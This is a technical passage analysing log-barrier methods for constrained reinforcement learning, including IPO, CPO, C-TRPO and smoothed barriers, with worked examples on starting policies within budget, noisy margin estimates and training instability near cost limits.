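Liu and colleagues choose t by experiment. They observe that a larger t gives higher reward and higher cost but slower convergence. Because reward and cost both rise with t, they can use a binary search, which needs on the order of log N trials from a large starting value N. In practice they usually start with t equal to the largest discounted return and find a suitable value within a few trials. They contrast this with a learned Lagrange multiplier, whose results on one task changed markedly when they varied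 its starting value between 0.01 and 0.1 and its learning rate between 0.001 and 0.01.

One hyperparameter that moves reward and cost in a known direction is easier to tune than two that interact. But the search for t casts doubt on the claim that a barrier keeps the agent within budget. In theory, the barrier optimum is strictly feasible for every t, so no value should need to be ruled out as infeasible. Yet Liu and colleagues describe searching for a feasible t that brings the cost down to the limit, which implies that some values leave the trained policy over budget. Testing each value takes a full training run. That is acceptable in a simulator, but on a physical system the tuning alone would break the limit that the barrier should enforce.

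The suggested starting value of t also depends on the units of reward. If the risky action has a reward of 1, the largest return is 1, so t starts at 1 and the best p is 0. If the reward is 10, t starts at 10 and the best p is 0.24. The task is the same in both cases, but the margin shrinks with the square of the reward scale because both t and the rewards increase.

Liu and colleagues add that t can stay fixed for a task when the limit changes. The example suggests that a fixed t leaves a larger share of a smaller budget unused. Its margin at the optimum is 1/t whatever the budget, so with t = 20 the agent leaves 20% of a budget of 0.25 unused, 50% of a budget of 0.1 and all of a budget of 0.05. *CSPO*, by contrast, groups IPO with methods that need carefully chosen penalty factors to avoid overly cautious policies or persistent violations.

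### The experiments

Liu and colleagues tested IPO on three simulated robot tasks and a grid world. They compared it with CPO and with a primal-dual method, which learns a Lagrange multiplier. They gave the primal-dual method the same clipped objective as IPO. PPO and TRPO, an earlier trust-region algorithm, served as baselines that ignore cost. Each result is averaged over ten runs with different random seeds.

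| Task | What earns reward | What the limit covers | Discounted limit | Limit on the mean per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Gather | Collecting 2 apples | Collecting any of 8 bombs | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Point-Circle | Running counter-clockwise along a circle | Leaving a safe region | 5 | 0.2 |
| HalfCheetah-Safe | Running | Exceeding a speed of 1 | 50 | not tested |
| Mars-Rover (grid world) | Crossing the grid in few steps | Falling into a hole | not tested | 0.01 |

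Under the discounted limits, IPO reached higher reward and lower cost than CPO. CPO converged faster, but its reward stopped improving once it met the constraint. The primal-dual method matched IPO's final policy on Point-Gather but varied much more during training. It did worst on Point-Circle, and on HalfCheetah-Safe it stayed under the limit but earned the lowest reward.

Liu and colleagues searched a grid of settings for the primal-dual method, yet they attribute its failure on Point-Circle to a bad starting multiplier and learning rate, both 0.01. This supports their point that the method is sensitive to its settings, but the result also compares a tuned IPO with a poorly tuned primal-dual method. The averages also don't show how individual runs ended. If five runs finish at a cost of 0.05 and five at 0.13, the mean of 0.09 is below a limit of 0.1, although half of the runs exceed it.

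CPO does not support limits on the mean cost per step, so the primal-dual method was the only baseline for them. IPO met the limit on all three tasks, while the primal-dual method sometimes converged to a policy that violated it. For such a limit, the cost advantage should measure the remaining undiscounted cost divided by the episode length, but the paper does not specify whether the implementation does this.

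To test several constraints at once, Liu and colleagues added a second kind of harmful ball, a mine, to Point-Gather. The agent faced three bombs and five mines (limits 0.04 and 0.06), four of each (0.05 and 0.05), or eight of each (0.1 and 0.1), and IPO satisfied both limits every time. This was a mild test, because the two constraints do not conflict and an agent that learns to steer around balls satisfies both. The walking-robot work is stronger evidence that a barrier can handle many constraints, since its constraints cover things as different as joint velocity, body contact and foot slippage, though it changes how IPO sets the limits.

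In a final experiment, the researchers added random noise with variances of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 to the effect of each action, which normally lies between −1 and 1. They report that IPO still found a satisfactory policy at a variance of 0.5 (a standard deviation of about 0.7), but do not claim this for 1.0.

### Unused budget

One experiment shows how a barrier method (IPO) and a hard-constraint method (CPO) differ when the limit is loose. Liu and colleagues raised the limit in Point-Gather from an average of 0.1 bombs per episode to 1. IPO then earned almost the same reward as PPO, and CPO almost the same as TRPO, so the constraint barely affected reward. But CPO's policy collected about 1 bomb per episode, while IPO's collected about 0.25. Liu and colleagues consider this an advantage of IPO, because CPO always pushes its cost up to the threshold while IPO keeps lowering its cost after meeting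 the limit.

This difference arises because CPO's objective does not reward reducing cost below the limit, so cost can rise whenever the reward gradient raises it. With a log barrier on the return, the implicit multiplier at a margin of 0.75 is still 1/(0.75t), or about 0.07 for t = 20. The agent therefore avoids a bomb unless collecting it brings at least that much extra reward. In Point-Gather, bombs give no reward and the agent has reason to hit one only when it lies on the way to an apple, so even a small penalty can remove most collisions.

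The lower cost is not an improvement under the definition of the constrained problem, which treats two policies with equal return and costs of 0.25 and 1 as equally good when the limit is 1. Ma and colleagues go further and treat the policy whose cost is closest to the budget as the better one, which would rank CPO's result above IPO's. Which judgment is right depends on what the budget represents. If every bomb does harm and the limit is only the most that anyone will tolerate, IPO's policy is better. If the budget is an allowance already paid for, such as energy, leaving some of it unused has no benefit and may reduce reward.

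However, unused budget is not a reliable sign of lost reward, as Ma and colleagues' own experiment with a simulated four-legged robot shows. The experiment had eight costs, each with a limit of 2, and three of them strongly affected the reward. Each figure is an average over five runs.

| Method | Reward | Abrupt changes of action | Body rotation | Vertical speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1.47 | 0.64 |
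| IPO with a budget that tightens during training | 0.86 | 1.52 | 1.63 | 0.60 |
| Ma and colleagues' method | 0.93 | 1.44 | 1.69 | 0.86 |

Plain IPO left more than half of its budget for abrupt changes unused. The version with a tightening budget used about three-quarters of it and gained 0.01 in reward, which is within the spread between runs. Ma and colleagues' method used a similar amount but earned a clearly higher reward. The extra reward probably came mostly from the path training took, since using more of the budget did little by itself.

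The margin at the optimum is 1/t divided by the implicit multiplier, so it is wide when extra cost would add little return. A wide margin lets a policy absorb a noisy estimate or an update that goes too far, but the margin is narrowest on tasks where extra cost would add the most return.

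## Starting from a policy already within budget

A log barrier can keep a policy within the budget only if the policy starts there. Training usually begins with a randomly initialised network, and random weights don't guarantee a low cost.

### What happens outside the budget

When the margin b is negative, log b is undefined, but a program may keep running. PyTorch, for example, computes the derivative of log b as 1/b, which is finite for negative b. The objective prints as "not a number", but the update still goes ahead with a weight of η/b on cost. This weight is negative, so subtracting the weighted cost gradient moves the policy toward higher cost.

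In the risky-action example with η = 0.05, an agent at p = 0.50 has a margin of −0.25 and a weight of −0.2, so the slope of its objective is 1.2, compared with 1 from reward alone. At p = 0.26, just over the limit, the weight is −5 and the slope is 6. The formula therefore pushes policies further over the limit, and pushes hardest on those that need only a small correction. OmniSafe's cap on the weight avoids this, as do barriers with a finite slope beyond the limit.

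IPO's pseudocode has no such safeguard, although the policy in at least one of its experiments starts over the limit. In the Point-Gather run with the looser limit of 1, Liu and colleagues report that the random policy hit about 0.8 bombs per episode at the first iteration. That is about eight times the limit of 0.1 in their main experiment on this task. The runs with two kinds of harmful ball probably started over their limits too. If a random agent hits balls in proportion to their number, then with three bombs and five mines it would hit about 0.3 bombs and 0.5 mines per episode, against limits of 0.04 and 0.06.

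Liu and colleagues write that an agent over any limit must first adjust its policy to satisfy the constraint. Since the trained policies ended up under the limit, the program must have handled negative margins, but the paper does not explain how.

### A safe policy that exists and one that is known

Slater's condition requires only that a strictly feasible policy exists. Point-Gather almost certainly satisfies it, since an agent that hardly moves should hit few or no bombs. A barrier method also needs the parameters of such a policy before training begins.

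Papers can blur the two requirements by giving them the same name. In *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2025) use "Slater's condition" for the assumption that the agent has a known starting policy whose margin is at least some positive number ν_s for every constraint. With this and several further assumptions, they prove that a log-barrier method with carefully chosen step sizes keeps every iterate within budget with high probability. They also point out that safe exploration is impossible without a safe initial policy. This follows from the definition, which also applies to the first policy the agent runs.

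Ni and Kamgarpour bound the error in an estimated margin with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded samples is likely to stray from its true value. In the risky-action example, at 95% confidence, the inequality can certify an agent that never takes the risky action after 24 episodes without a cost. An agent at p = 0.20 needs about 600 episodes for an even chance of passing. The test also has to run the policy, so if the policy is unsafe, the agent has already been over budget for those episodes. Safe exploration therefore needs evidence from another source, such as a simulator, old records or an engineer's knowledge of the system.

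If no policy within budget is available, training has to start with one that exceeds it. The agent can either lower its cost before pursuing reward or train under a temporary, looser limit that tightens toward the budget. Either way, it gives up safe exploration until its policy is within budget.

### Lowering cost first

The classical remedy is a first phase, called phase I, that ignores the objective and searches for a strictly feasible point. In reinforcement learning, the agent minimises its predicted cost under the usual limit on policy change, then switches to the barrier objective once that cost is below budget.

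Suppose the agent in the example starts at p = 0.50 and minimises cost with PPO's clipped objective, solving each update fully. Then p falls to 0.40, 0.28 and 0.136. The first three batches exceed the budget and the fourth is within it. The agent learns nothing about reward during these updates, and it may overshoot into a needlessly cautious policy, as it does here.

Slater's condition does not ensure that this phase ends. For example, an agent might act in two states that its network cannot distinguish, so it picks action A with the same probability x in both. It incurs a cost of 1 if its two actions differ, 0.4 if both are A, and 0 if neither is. Its expected cost is 2x − 1.6x². If it starts at x = 0.8, gradient descent on cost takes it to x = 1, where the cost is 0.4. With a budget of 0.25, it stays over the limit indefinitely, even though x = 0 has zero cost.

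Having several constraints makes the phase slower. One simple approach is to pick a violated constraint, lower its cost until the policy satisfies it, and move on to the next. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, whose walking robots have 11 constraints, rejects this approach because fixing violations one at a time becomes harder as the number of constraints grows.

### Recovery with hysteresis

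An agent that starts within budget can still exceed it later, because of a noisy estimate or a step that goes too far, so a cost-only phase has to be available throughout training. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, build one into C-TRPO, which places the barrier in the limit on policy change instead of the objective. C-TRPO adds a term to the distance between the old and new policies. This term becomes infinitely steep as the new policy's predicted cost reaches the budget and is infinite beyond it. Like the plain logarithm, it is undefined if the old policy is over budget. In that case, C-TRPO drops the barrier and the reward and takes a step that only lowers cost.

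Milosevic and colleagues found that an agent that started over budget could get stuck at the limit if it went back to maximizing reward as soon as its cost was within budget. A likely reason is that a policy just under the limit has almost no room to move towards higher cost, and noise in its cost estimates keeps sending it back to recovery. For example, at p = 0.249 the risky-action agent is within its budget of 0.25, but nearly four in ten batches of 20 episodes have an average cost above 0.25.

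They use hysteresis to keep the agent from switching back and forth around a single threshold. Recovery starts when cost exceeds the full budget d, but ends only when cost has fallen to a lower level, set at 0.8d in all their experiments. In the example, the agent would resume learning about reward at p = 0.20, where only one batch in five gives a false alarm.

They tested the effect of hysteresis on eight simulated robot tasks with five random seeds each. They measured safety by cost regret, which adds up the amount by which each iterate exceeds the budget, so violations early in training count even if the final policy is safe. Hysteresis made both C-TRPO and CPO safer and slightly lowered C-TRPO's return. C-TRPO without hysteresis still had lower cost regret than CPO with it, so hysteresis accounts for only part of C-TRPO's advantage.

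Milosevic and colleagues prove that a policy that starts within budget stays there, for an idealised version that takes infinitely small steps with exact gradients. The proof does not show that a policy that starts over budget will get back within it. In their later paper on the central path, they list the reliance on recovery as a drawback of C-TRPO and replace its barrier with a penalty that is defined everywhere.

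### A temporary limit

Instead of suspending the barrier, an agent can move it. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, the researchers keep IPO's objective but recompute each constraint's limit before every update:

d_now = max( d, J_C(π_k) + α·d )

A policy comfortably within budget faces the true limit d. A policy over budget faces a temporary limit slightly above its current cost, so its margin is α·d and the logarithm is defined. This limit falls as the cost falls. Each constraint has its own limit, so the agent can reduce all its violations at once while it learns the task. The researchers also replaced PPO with TRPO, partly because TRPO's line search can check a step against the limits before accepting it.

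In the risky-action example with t = 100 and α = 0.02, an agent at p = 0.50 gets a temporary limit of 0.505, and the best p under that limit is 0.495. If the agent solves each update exactly, p falls by 0.005 per round, drops below the true limit after about 50 rounds and settles at 0.24. The cost-only phase took three rounds but ignored reward.

The method can also raise cost instead of lowering it. At the start of an update, the margin is at least α·d, so the weight on cost is at most 1/(t·α·d). In the example, with t = 100 and α = 0.02, this maximum is 2, enough to outweigh a reward slope of 1. With α = 0.2 it is only 0.2. The temporary limit is then 0.55 and the best p under it is 0.54, so the agent moves further over budget with every update.

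The robot experiments fit this account. The researchers varied t and α on a four-legged robot called Raibo, and the constraint on unwanted body velocity (motion in uncommanded directions), which had a limit of 0.35, responded most clearly.

| t | α | t·α | Unwanted body velocity after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.44 |
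| 1,000 | 0.02 | 20 | 0.45 |

Both settings with t·α = 20 left the trained robot over the limit by a similar amount, as the formula for the maximum weight would suggest. Values that are too small cause other problems. With α = 0.002, the line search allowed only small policy changes, especially early in training, when the policy was most random. With t = 10, the robot met every limit by a wide margin but followed its movement commands less well. The researchers used t = 100 and α = 0.02 for all seven simulated robots and every set of constraints, which suggests that a workable setting transfers well.

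The printed formula also works only if d is positive. One of the 11 constraints requires the robot to lift its feet, and the researchers express it as an upper limit on the negative of foot height, with d = −0.07 for some robots. Here α·d is negative, so a policy over the limit would get a temporary limit below its current cost, and the logarithm would again be undefined. An implementation would need to use the absolute value of d or something similar.

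The paper states that safe exploration is unimportant for its purposes because its robots train in simulation. On a physical robot, the same schedule would run unsafe policies until the temporary limit reached the real one.

### Starting from a trained policy

Starting from a pretrained policy can preserve safe exploration if the policy was trained somewhere harmless and stays within budget on the real system. The walking-robot work offers some evidence that this is possible. The researchers trained a teacher policy in simulation with information that a real robot lacks, such as the exact shape of the ground. They then trained a student policy to imitate the teacher from sensor readings alone and installed it on two physical robots without further training.

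In about 25 minutes of outdoor data from Raibo, the costs were 0.007 for joint angles outside their permitted range, 0.001 for excessive joint speed, and 0.002 for excessive torque. Each limit was 0.025, so the student policy would have been a strictly feasible starting point for further learning under these three limits. The robot's sensors could not directly check the other constraints, including those on foot slippage and body contact, so the policy's margins on them are unknown.

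This kind of transfer needs a good simulator. The researchers varied friction, motor properties and delays during training so that the policy would not depend on their exact values. Without a simulator, an agent could learn by imitating demonstrations, but the researchers note that these are often scarce or unavailable for complex robots. A language model fine-tuned on approved answers is another possible start, though its margin below the budget would also need checking.

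A very safe starting policy can be hard to learn from. Ni and Kamgarpour's convergence proof requires the policy to stay random enough to explore, and they show that common ways of turning network outputs into action probabilities stop meeting this requirement as the policy approaches a deterministic one. In the example, an agent at p = 0.001 has almost all of its budget unused, but only about one in 50 batches of 20 episodes includes the risky action. If the network sets p through a softmax, the gradient of the return is also about 160 times smaller than at p = 0.20. The agent would stay within budget at first, but could take a very long time to learn how much risk the budget allows.

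## Why training becomes unstable near the limit

An agent that starts with most of its budget unused moves towards the limit as it learns, since higher reward usually comes with higher cost. The log barrier is strongest near the limit, but training is also least stable there, for four reasons. A gradient step can be longer than the remaining margin. The agent has to divide by a noisy estimate of the margin. It often uses the same estimate for hundreds of updates. Common optimisers rescale gradients, which weakens the barrier's push away from the limit.

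### How the gradient and curvature grow

The barrier adds −(η/b)·∇J_C to the gradient, so halving the margin doubles its push. Differentiating again gives its curvature:

−(η/b²) · ∇J_C ∇J_Cᵀ − (η/b) · ∇²J_C

Near the limit the first term dominates, and halving the margin quadruples it. In the risky-action example with η = 0.01, shrinking the margin from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the implicit multiplier from 0.2 to 10 and the curvature from 4 to 10,000.

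The first term acts only along the cost gradient, so near the limit the objective is shaped like a narrow ridge that runs parallel to the limit. A learning rate small enough not to overshoot the ridge makes slow progress along it. This may be one reason why Liu and colleagues found that a larger t, which moves the ridge closer to the limit, slows convergence.

Convergence proofs for gradient ascent usually assume that the objective is smooth, meaning its gradient changes by at most some constant M times the distance moved. Any learning rate up to 1/M then improves the objective at every step. Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour (2019), in *Safe non-smooth black-box optimization with application to policy search*, point out that no such M exists for a log barrier, because its gradient grows without bound. They add that, for the same reason, the known running-time bounds for first-order barrier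 methods were exponential until recent work with adaptive step sizes.

Ni and Kamgarpour use a local smoothness constant M, which holds in the region where every margin stays at least half as large as it is at the current policy. M contains one term proportional to η/b and another proportional to η/b², where η is the barrier weight and b is the margin, so the learning rate their proof allows near the limit shrinks with the square of the margin.

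### Steps longer than the margin

The simplest failure can occur even with exact gradients. If the risky-action agent adjusts p directly with a learning rate of 0.05, starting from p = 0.10, it settles at p = 0.20 when t = 20. When t = 100, the best p is 0.24, but the agent moves to 0.147, 0.192, 0.233 and then 0.253, which is over budget. At p = 0.233 the slope correctly points up, but the step of 0.020 is larger than the remaining margin of 0.017.

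For a learning rate α, one step changes the margin from b to b − α + αη/b. The smallest possible new margin is 2√(αη) − α, which is positive only if α is below 4η. In this example, the learning rate must therefore be below 0.2 for t = 20, 0.04 for t = 100 and 0.004 for t = 1,000 to guarantee that a step cannot cross the limit. Raising t in stages at a fixed learning rate will eventually break this condition.

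A learning rate below 4η can still fail in the opposite direction. If the agent with t = 20 and a learning rate of 0.05 starts at p = 0.249, the slope is −49 and the step is −2.45, more than the whole range of p. The agent ends up at p = 0, which is within budget but earns nothing. If a second constraint required the agent to take the risky action at least 10% of the time, the same step would violate it. Any fixed learning rate will overshoot like this if the margin is small enough.

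For a neural network policy, the shortest distance to the limit in parameter space is, to first order, the margin divided by the length of the cost gradient. *CSPO* uses this formula to bring a policy back from outside the budget. Where cost rises steeply, a policy with a margin of 1 can be very close to the limit. PPO's clip does not adjust for this distance, since it allows the same relative change in an action's probability at every margin.

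Ni and Kamgarpour kept IPO within budget throughout training on a 6×6 grid world, but they had to tune its fixed step size by hand because larger steps could lead to violations.

### Dividing by a noisy estimate

Suppose the budget is 25 and a policy's true expected cost is 24, so its margin is 1. The agent runs 100 episodes whose costs have a standard deviation of 15, so their average has a standard error of 1.5. If the errors are normally distributed, the estimates are as follows.

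| Average cost in the batch | Estimated margin | Estimated implicit multiplier | Share of batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 or more | 0 or less | Undefined or negative | 25% |
| 24.5 to 25 | 0 to 0.5 | More than twice the true value | 12% |
| 23 to 24.5 | 0.5 to 2 | Between half and twice the true value | 38% |
| Below 23 | More than 2 | Less than half the true value | 25% |

In one batch in four, the estimated cost of a policy that meets its budget is above the limit. An implementation that caps the cost multiplier then applies the maximum to a policy that did not need it, and one without a safeguard pushes cost up. The multiplier is also overstated at least fourfold in about one batch in 18, and understated at least threefold in about one in 11.

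These errors do not average out over many batches, because dividing by a noisy estimate of the margin biases the multiplier. Suppose the true margin is 1, and half of the batches estimate it at 0.5 and half at 1.5. The average estimate is correct, but the multipliers are 2η and 0.67η, which average 1.33η instead of η. As long as the estimates stay positive, this bias makes the agent too cautious on average, but a single batch that understates the multiplier can still push the agent over the limit.

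In *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022) identify the rising variance of the estimated barrier gradient and the barrier's lack of smoothness as obstacles to proving convergence. They prove convergence despite both by adapting the step size during training.

The 2019 paper by Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour instead divides by a lower confidence bound, a number the true margin exceeds with high probability. This deliberately overstates the multiplier, so most errors are on the side of caution, but it needs much more data. In the worked example, a 95% bound subtracts about 2.5 from the estimated margin, and the bound is positive in only about one batch in six. With 2,500 episodes instead of 100, the standard error falls to 0.3 and the bound is positive in about 95% of batches.

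### How many trajectories an accurate gradient needs

Ni and Kamgarpour's Lemma 3.4 states how much data is enough. To estimate the barrier gradient to within ε with probability 1 − δ, an agent needs a number of trajectories n of order

η² · log(1/δ) / ( ε² · (1 − γ)⁶ · b⁴ )

where b is the smallest margin. Halving that margin multiplies the requirement by 16, and cutting it to a tenth multiplies it by 10,000. If 100 episodes were enough at a margin of 1, the agent would need a million at a margin of 0.1.

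The fourth power comes from the division. If the estimated margin is b̂, the error in the multiplier is

η/b̂ − η/b = η · (b − b̂) / (b̂ · b)

which is roughly η/b² times the error in the margin. That error shrinks as 1/√n, so keeping the product below ε takes n proportional to η²/(ε²b⁴). The agent also has to estimate the cost gradient, but the barrier multiplies that error only by η/b, so its requirement grows only as 1/b². Close to the limit, most of the data therefore goes into measuring the margin.

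The law applies when ε and η stay fixed as the margin shrinks. If the allowed error instead grew in proportion to the multiplier, which grows as 1/b, halving the margin would require only 4 times as many trajectories. Ni and Kamgarpour's safety proof, however, requires ε to shrink along with η, and the margin it guarantees is also proportional to η. The number of trajectories per update then grows as η⁻⁴, so lowering η from 0.05 to 0.01 multiplies it by 625.

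The lemma gives a sufficient number, which may be far more than necessary. At γ = 0.99, the factor (1 − γ)⁻⁶ alone is a trillion. Ni and Kamgarpour leave open whether the large number near the limit is inherent in safe exploration or comes from their algorithm and its analysis.

The grid-world experiment supports the direction of the law but does not test its exponent. It used γ = 0.7 and η = 0.01 and estimated the barrier gradient from 100 to 3,000 trajectories at points with different margins. Points closer to the limit needed more trajectories for an accurate estimate. Using too few also made the step sizes more variable, because the method calculates them from the same estimates. Training used 3,000 trajectories for every update, in a problem with 36 cells and four actions.

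### One estimate for many updates

PPO reuses each batch for many gradient steps on small random subsets, called minibatches. Ten passes over a batch split into 32 minibatches make 320 steps, and the agent runs no new episodes between them. The pseudocode in *CSPO*, which uses a Lagrange multiplier instead of a barrier, is typical. The algorithm measures the old policy's cost once and updates the multiplier only after the inner loop. The loop stops early if the policy has moved too far from the old one, but that threshold does not depend on the margin to the cost limit.

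In the risky-action example, putting the surrogate inside the logarithm prevented the overshoot that a fixed multiplier allowed. But the surrogate's prediction starts from the measured cost, so it carries any measurement error through the whole loop.

Suppose the barrier objective in the worked example is highest at a margin of 1, where the policy already is. If the batch average is 22 instead of 24, the predicted margin is 3, and the update raises cost by 2 to bring the predicted margin down to 1. The true cost is then 26, which is over the budget of 25. Even with a perfect surrogate, the policy ends over budget whenever the batch understates cost by more than 1, which happens in one batch out of four. Extra gradient steps on the same batch do not help, since they all use the same wrong estimate.

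Minibatches add further noise. The surrogate multiplies any error in a minibatch's average cost advantage by 1/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.99 an error of 0.01 shifts the predicted margin by 1. In the example, that is enough to reduce the predicted margin to zero, where the logarithm is undefined, even if the full batch predicts a safe policy.

Lee and colleagues had a related problem with a deep-learning version of their barrier on action values. They explain in their implementation notes that a step computed from sampled state-action pairs can push pairs outside the sample over their limits, which can seriously destabilise learning. They therefore replace the logarithm beyond the limit with a function that is defined there. Policy networks have the same weakness, because a step computed on one minibatch also changes the agent's behaviour in states outside that minibatch.

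### Optimisers that rescale gradients

Adam, the optimiser that Liu and colleagues suggest for IPO, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient. It moves the parameter by the learning rate times the first average, divided by the square root of the second, so the steps would be the same size if every gradient were 100 times larger.

Adam weakens the barrier's push away from the limit. With its usual settings, the newest gradient has a weight of 0.1 in the average of gradients, and its square has a weight of 0.001 in the average of squared gradients. A single gradient far larger than those before it therefore moves a parameter by at most about 0.1/√0.001, or 3.2 learning rates. Suppose the slope for the risky-action agent with t = 100 has been about 0.5, and the agent then reaches p = 0.2499, where the slope is −99. The new slope is about 200 times as large as the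 recent ones, but the step away from the limit is only about three times as long as the recent steps towards it.

The large gradient also stays in the optimizer's running average of squared gradients for roughly a thousand steps. Until it fades, an ordinary gradient of 0.5 moves p by only about a sixth of the learning rate. One batch that happens to put the estimated margin near zero can therefore slow learning long afterwards, even if the true margin was well above zero.

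Rescaling also has a benefit, because it prevents the huge backward jumps that plain gradient steps make near the limit. The algorithm in Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour's paper also divides out the gradient's size, but it then caps the step length in proportion to the estimated margin. Adam has no such cap, so its steps can be as long at a margin of 0.001 as at a margin of 0.1. This follows from Adam's update rule, but Liu and colleagues do not examine the effect, so how much it matters for a neural-network policy is uncertain.

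### Constraints that block each other

Even with exact estimates, an agent close to a constraint limit can move away from it only if some change to the policy lowers the constrained cost. The barrier's gradient is the implicit multiplier times the cost gradient, so it is small where the cost gradient is close to zero. With several constraints, the barrier gradients can also cancel, because moving away from one limit may mean moving towards another.

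Ni and Kamgarpour rule this out with a condition that extends one by Mangasarian and Fromovitz from 1967. The original condition concerns only policies exactly on a limit. It requires a direction in parameter space that increases the margin of every constraint whose margin is zero. The extended Mangasarian-Fromovitz condition also covers policies near a limit and sets a minimum rate. It requires two positive constants, ν and ℓ, such that every permitted policy has a direction s of length 1 with

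⟨s, ∇bᵢ⟩ > ℓ for every constraint i with 0 < bᵢ ≤ ν

A small change in some direction s must improve all the nearly exhausted margins at once, each at a rate above ℓ. The barrier gradients from those constraints then all have a positive component along s, so they cannot cancel. If no reward or cost gradient is longer than L, and the barrier weight η is at most ν, every stationary point of the barrier objective has margins of at least ηℓ/(mL) for m constraints.

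To show what can happen without the condition, Ni and Kamgarpour construct a problem with two variables, x and y. In its simplest form, the aim is to make y as small as possible subject to

y³ + x ≥ 0 and y³ − 2x ≥ 0

The permitted region narrows to a point at x = y = 0, which is the best solution. There, the first margin grows only if x increases and the second only if x decreases, so no direction increases both. The barrier solution is y = 6η and x = −54η³, with margins of 162η³ and 324η³. Reducing η from 0.05 to 0.01 shrinks the smaller margin from about 0.02 to about 0.00016, a factor of 125, compared with a factor of 5 in the risky-action example. By Lemma 3.4, at a fixed accuracy, the same reduction multiplies the number of trajectories needed by about 10 million here, compared with 25 in the risky-action example.

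Higher powers of y narrow the corridor further, and replacing y³ with y²ᵏ⁺¹ gives a margin of order η²ᵏ⁺¹. Ni and Kamgarpour also write that, without their condition, iterates can come within order exp(−1/η) of the limit. This is a worst-case guarantee, and their example does not get that close. The proof uses the fact that the barrier objective never decreases during training if the gradients are accurate enough and the steps are small enough. Because the return can rise by only a limited amount, the barrier term can fall by at most that amount, and log b by at most that amount divided by η.

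In the risky-action example with η = 0.05, an agent that starts at p = 0 could increase its return by at most 1. The argument therefore guarantees a margin of 0.25 · exp(−20), or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, although the agent settles at a margin of 0.05. Such a weak guarantee has little practical use, since the corresponding theorem requires on the order of exp(4/η) trajectories per update, which is about 5.5 × 10³⁴ at η = 0.05.

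Ni and Kamgarpour describe their condition as trivially satisfied when there is only one constraint. That relies on their other assumptions about the policy class, because the cost gradient must not vanish near the limit. The earlier agent that cannot distinguish its two states has an expected cost of 2x − 1.6x², which peaks at 0.625 when x = 0.625. If the budget is also 0.625, the margin and the cost gradient both reach zero at that point, and the condition fails with a single constraint.

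## Smoothed and permeable barriers

The log barrier is undefined for a policy over budget, and its slope grows without bound as a policy approaches the budget from below. A smoothed barrier follows the logarithm while the policy is well under budget, then switches near the limit to a line or a parabola that continues past it. Every policy then has a penalty with a finite slope, so training can start from any policy, even one that is over budget, but a large enough reward can now outweigh the penalty for going over.

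### The linear extension

In *Constrained Deep Networks*, Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues (2019) proposed a linear extension of the log barrier for neural networks that mark out regions in images, where a constraint might cap the size of a target region. Finding starting weights that satisfy every constraint is hard for these networks, which had kept others from using log barriers there. Exterior penalties don't require such weights, but they are flat inside the limits. An update that fixes a violated constraint can therefore break one that was satisfied, and training can swing between the two.

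Let x = J_C − d be the overrun, which is the margin with its sign reversed. The penalty to subtract from the return is

ψ(x) = −(1/t) · log(−x)  if x ≤ −1/t²

ψ(x) = t·x − (1/t) · log(1/t²) + 1/t  otherwise

The two pieces meet at x = −1/t², where both equal −(1/t) · log(1/t²), because the t·x term in the linear piece is −1/t and cancels the final 1/t. Their slopes also match there, since the logarithmic piece has slope −1/(t·x) = t and the linear piece has slope t. The implicit multiplier is therefore η/b until the margin b shrinks to η², and 1/η = t from there on.

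In the risky-action example with t = 20, the joint is at a margin of 0.0025.

| p | Margin | Weight on cost, plain logarithm | Weight on cost, linear extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2475 | 0.0025 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.249 | 0.001 | 50 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 0 | Undefined | 20 |
| 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.2 | 20 |

The best p is still 0.20, but at p = 0.50 the plain formula pushes the agent further out, while the extension pushes it back with a slope of −19.

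A parabola can replace the line below a margin δ. If it matches the logarithm's value, slope and curvature at δ, the weight on cost below δ is η(2δ − b)/δ², which keeps growing with the overrun, whereas the line's weight stays at t.

### What a finite slope gives up

With a slope capped at t, the agent exceeds the budget whenever the reward per unit of cost exceeds t. Suppose the risky action has a reward of r instead of 1, and t is still 20. For r below 20, the best p is 0.25 − 1/(20r), which is about 0.247 at r = 19. At r = 21, the reward rises faster than the penalty at every p, so the best p is 1. If extra cost brought diminishing returns, the agent would instead stop where one more unit of cost adds exactly t in reward. In a convex problem, the budget holds only if t exceeds the optimal Lagrange multiplier, the same condition that applies to the coefficient of an exterior penalty.

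If a parabola replaces the line at the same margin of 0.0025, the violation grows more gradually as r increases. With r = 60, the agent settles at p = 0.2525, slightly over budget, whereas with the line it would go to 1. But at p = 0.50 the weight on cost would be 2,040, and the resulting gradient step could move the agent far back.

Kervadec and colleagues prove that the m/t bound on lost return also holds for their extension. As in the earlier proof, each constraint contributes its implicit multiplier times its margin. This product is 1/t on the logarithmic piece, less than 1/t on the line inside the budget, and negative outside it, so the total is at most m/t. The bound therefore holds even for an over-budget solution, but it is not useful there because such a policy can easily earn more than the best permitted one. So they present it as a certificate for feasible solutions with convex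 losses.

*Bounding boxes for weakly supervised segmentation* (2020) uses the linear extension and raises t during training, as the classical method does. With a plain logarithm, a small t only widens the margin. With the extension, the cap means that a small t also weakens the push back toward the budget once the agent is outside it. In the example with r = 1, the best p is 0 at t = 2 but 1 at t = 0.5, so a schedule that starts with t too low can lead the agent out of the budget early in training.

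Large values of t bring back the instability near the limit. The curvature of the extended barrier has a maximum, unlike that of the plain logarithm, but in the example this maximum is t³, or a million at t = 100. The earlier agent with t = 100 and a learning rate of 0.05 climbed to p = 0.253, just over budget. Under the linear extension its next slope is −99, so it drops to p = 0 and starts again. The extension does not prevent further crossings, and the agent goes on to repeat a cycle of seven policies, one of which, at about 0.255, is over budget.

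### Capped multipliers in public code

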